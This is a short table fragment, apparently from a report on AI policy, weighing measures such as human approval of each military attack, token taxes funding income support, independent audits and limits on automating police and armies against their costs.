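| A human decision on each attack | Unknown | Help | Help | Weapons become slower and easier to jam |
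| Token taxes that pay for income support | Help | Unknown | Unknown | AI costs more, and people depend on the state |
| Independent audits | Unknown | Help | Unknown | Secrets may leak to competitors or enemies |
| Limits on automating police and armies | Help | Help | Help | More officers and soldiers face danger |
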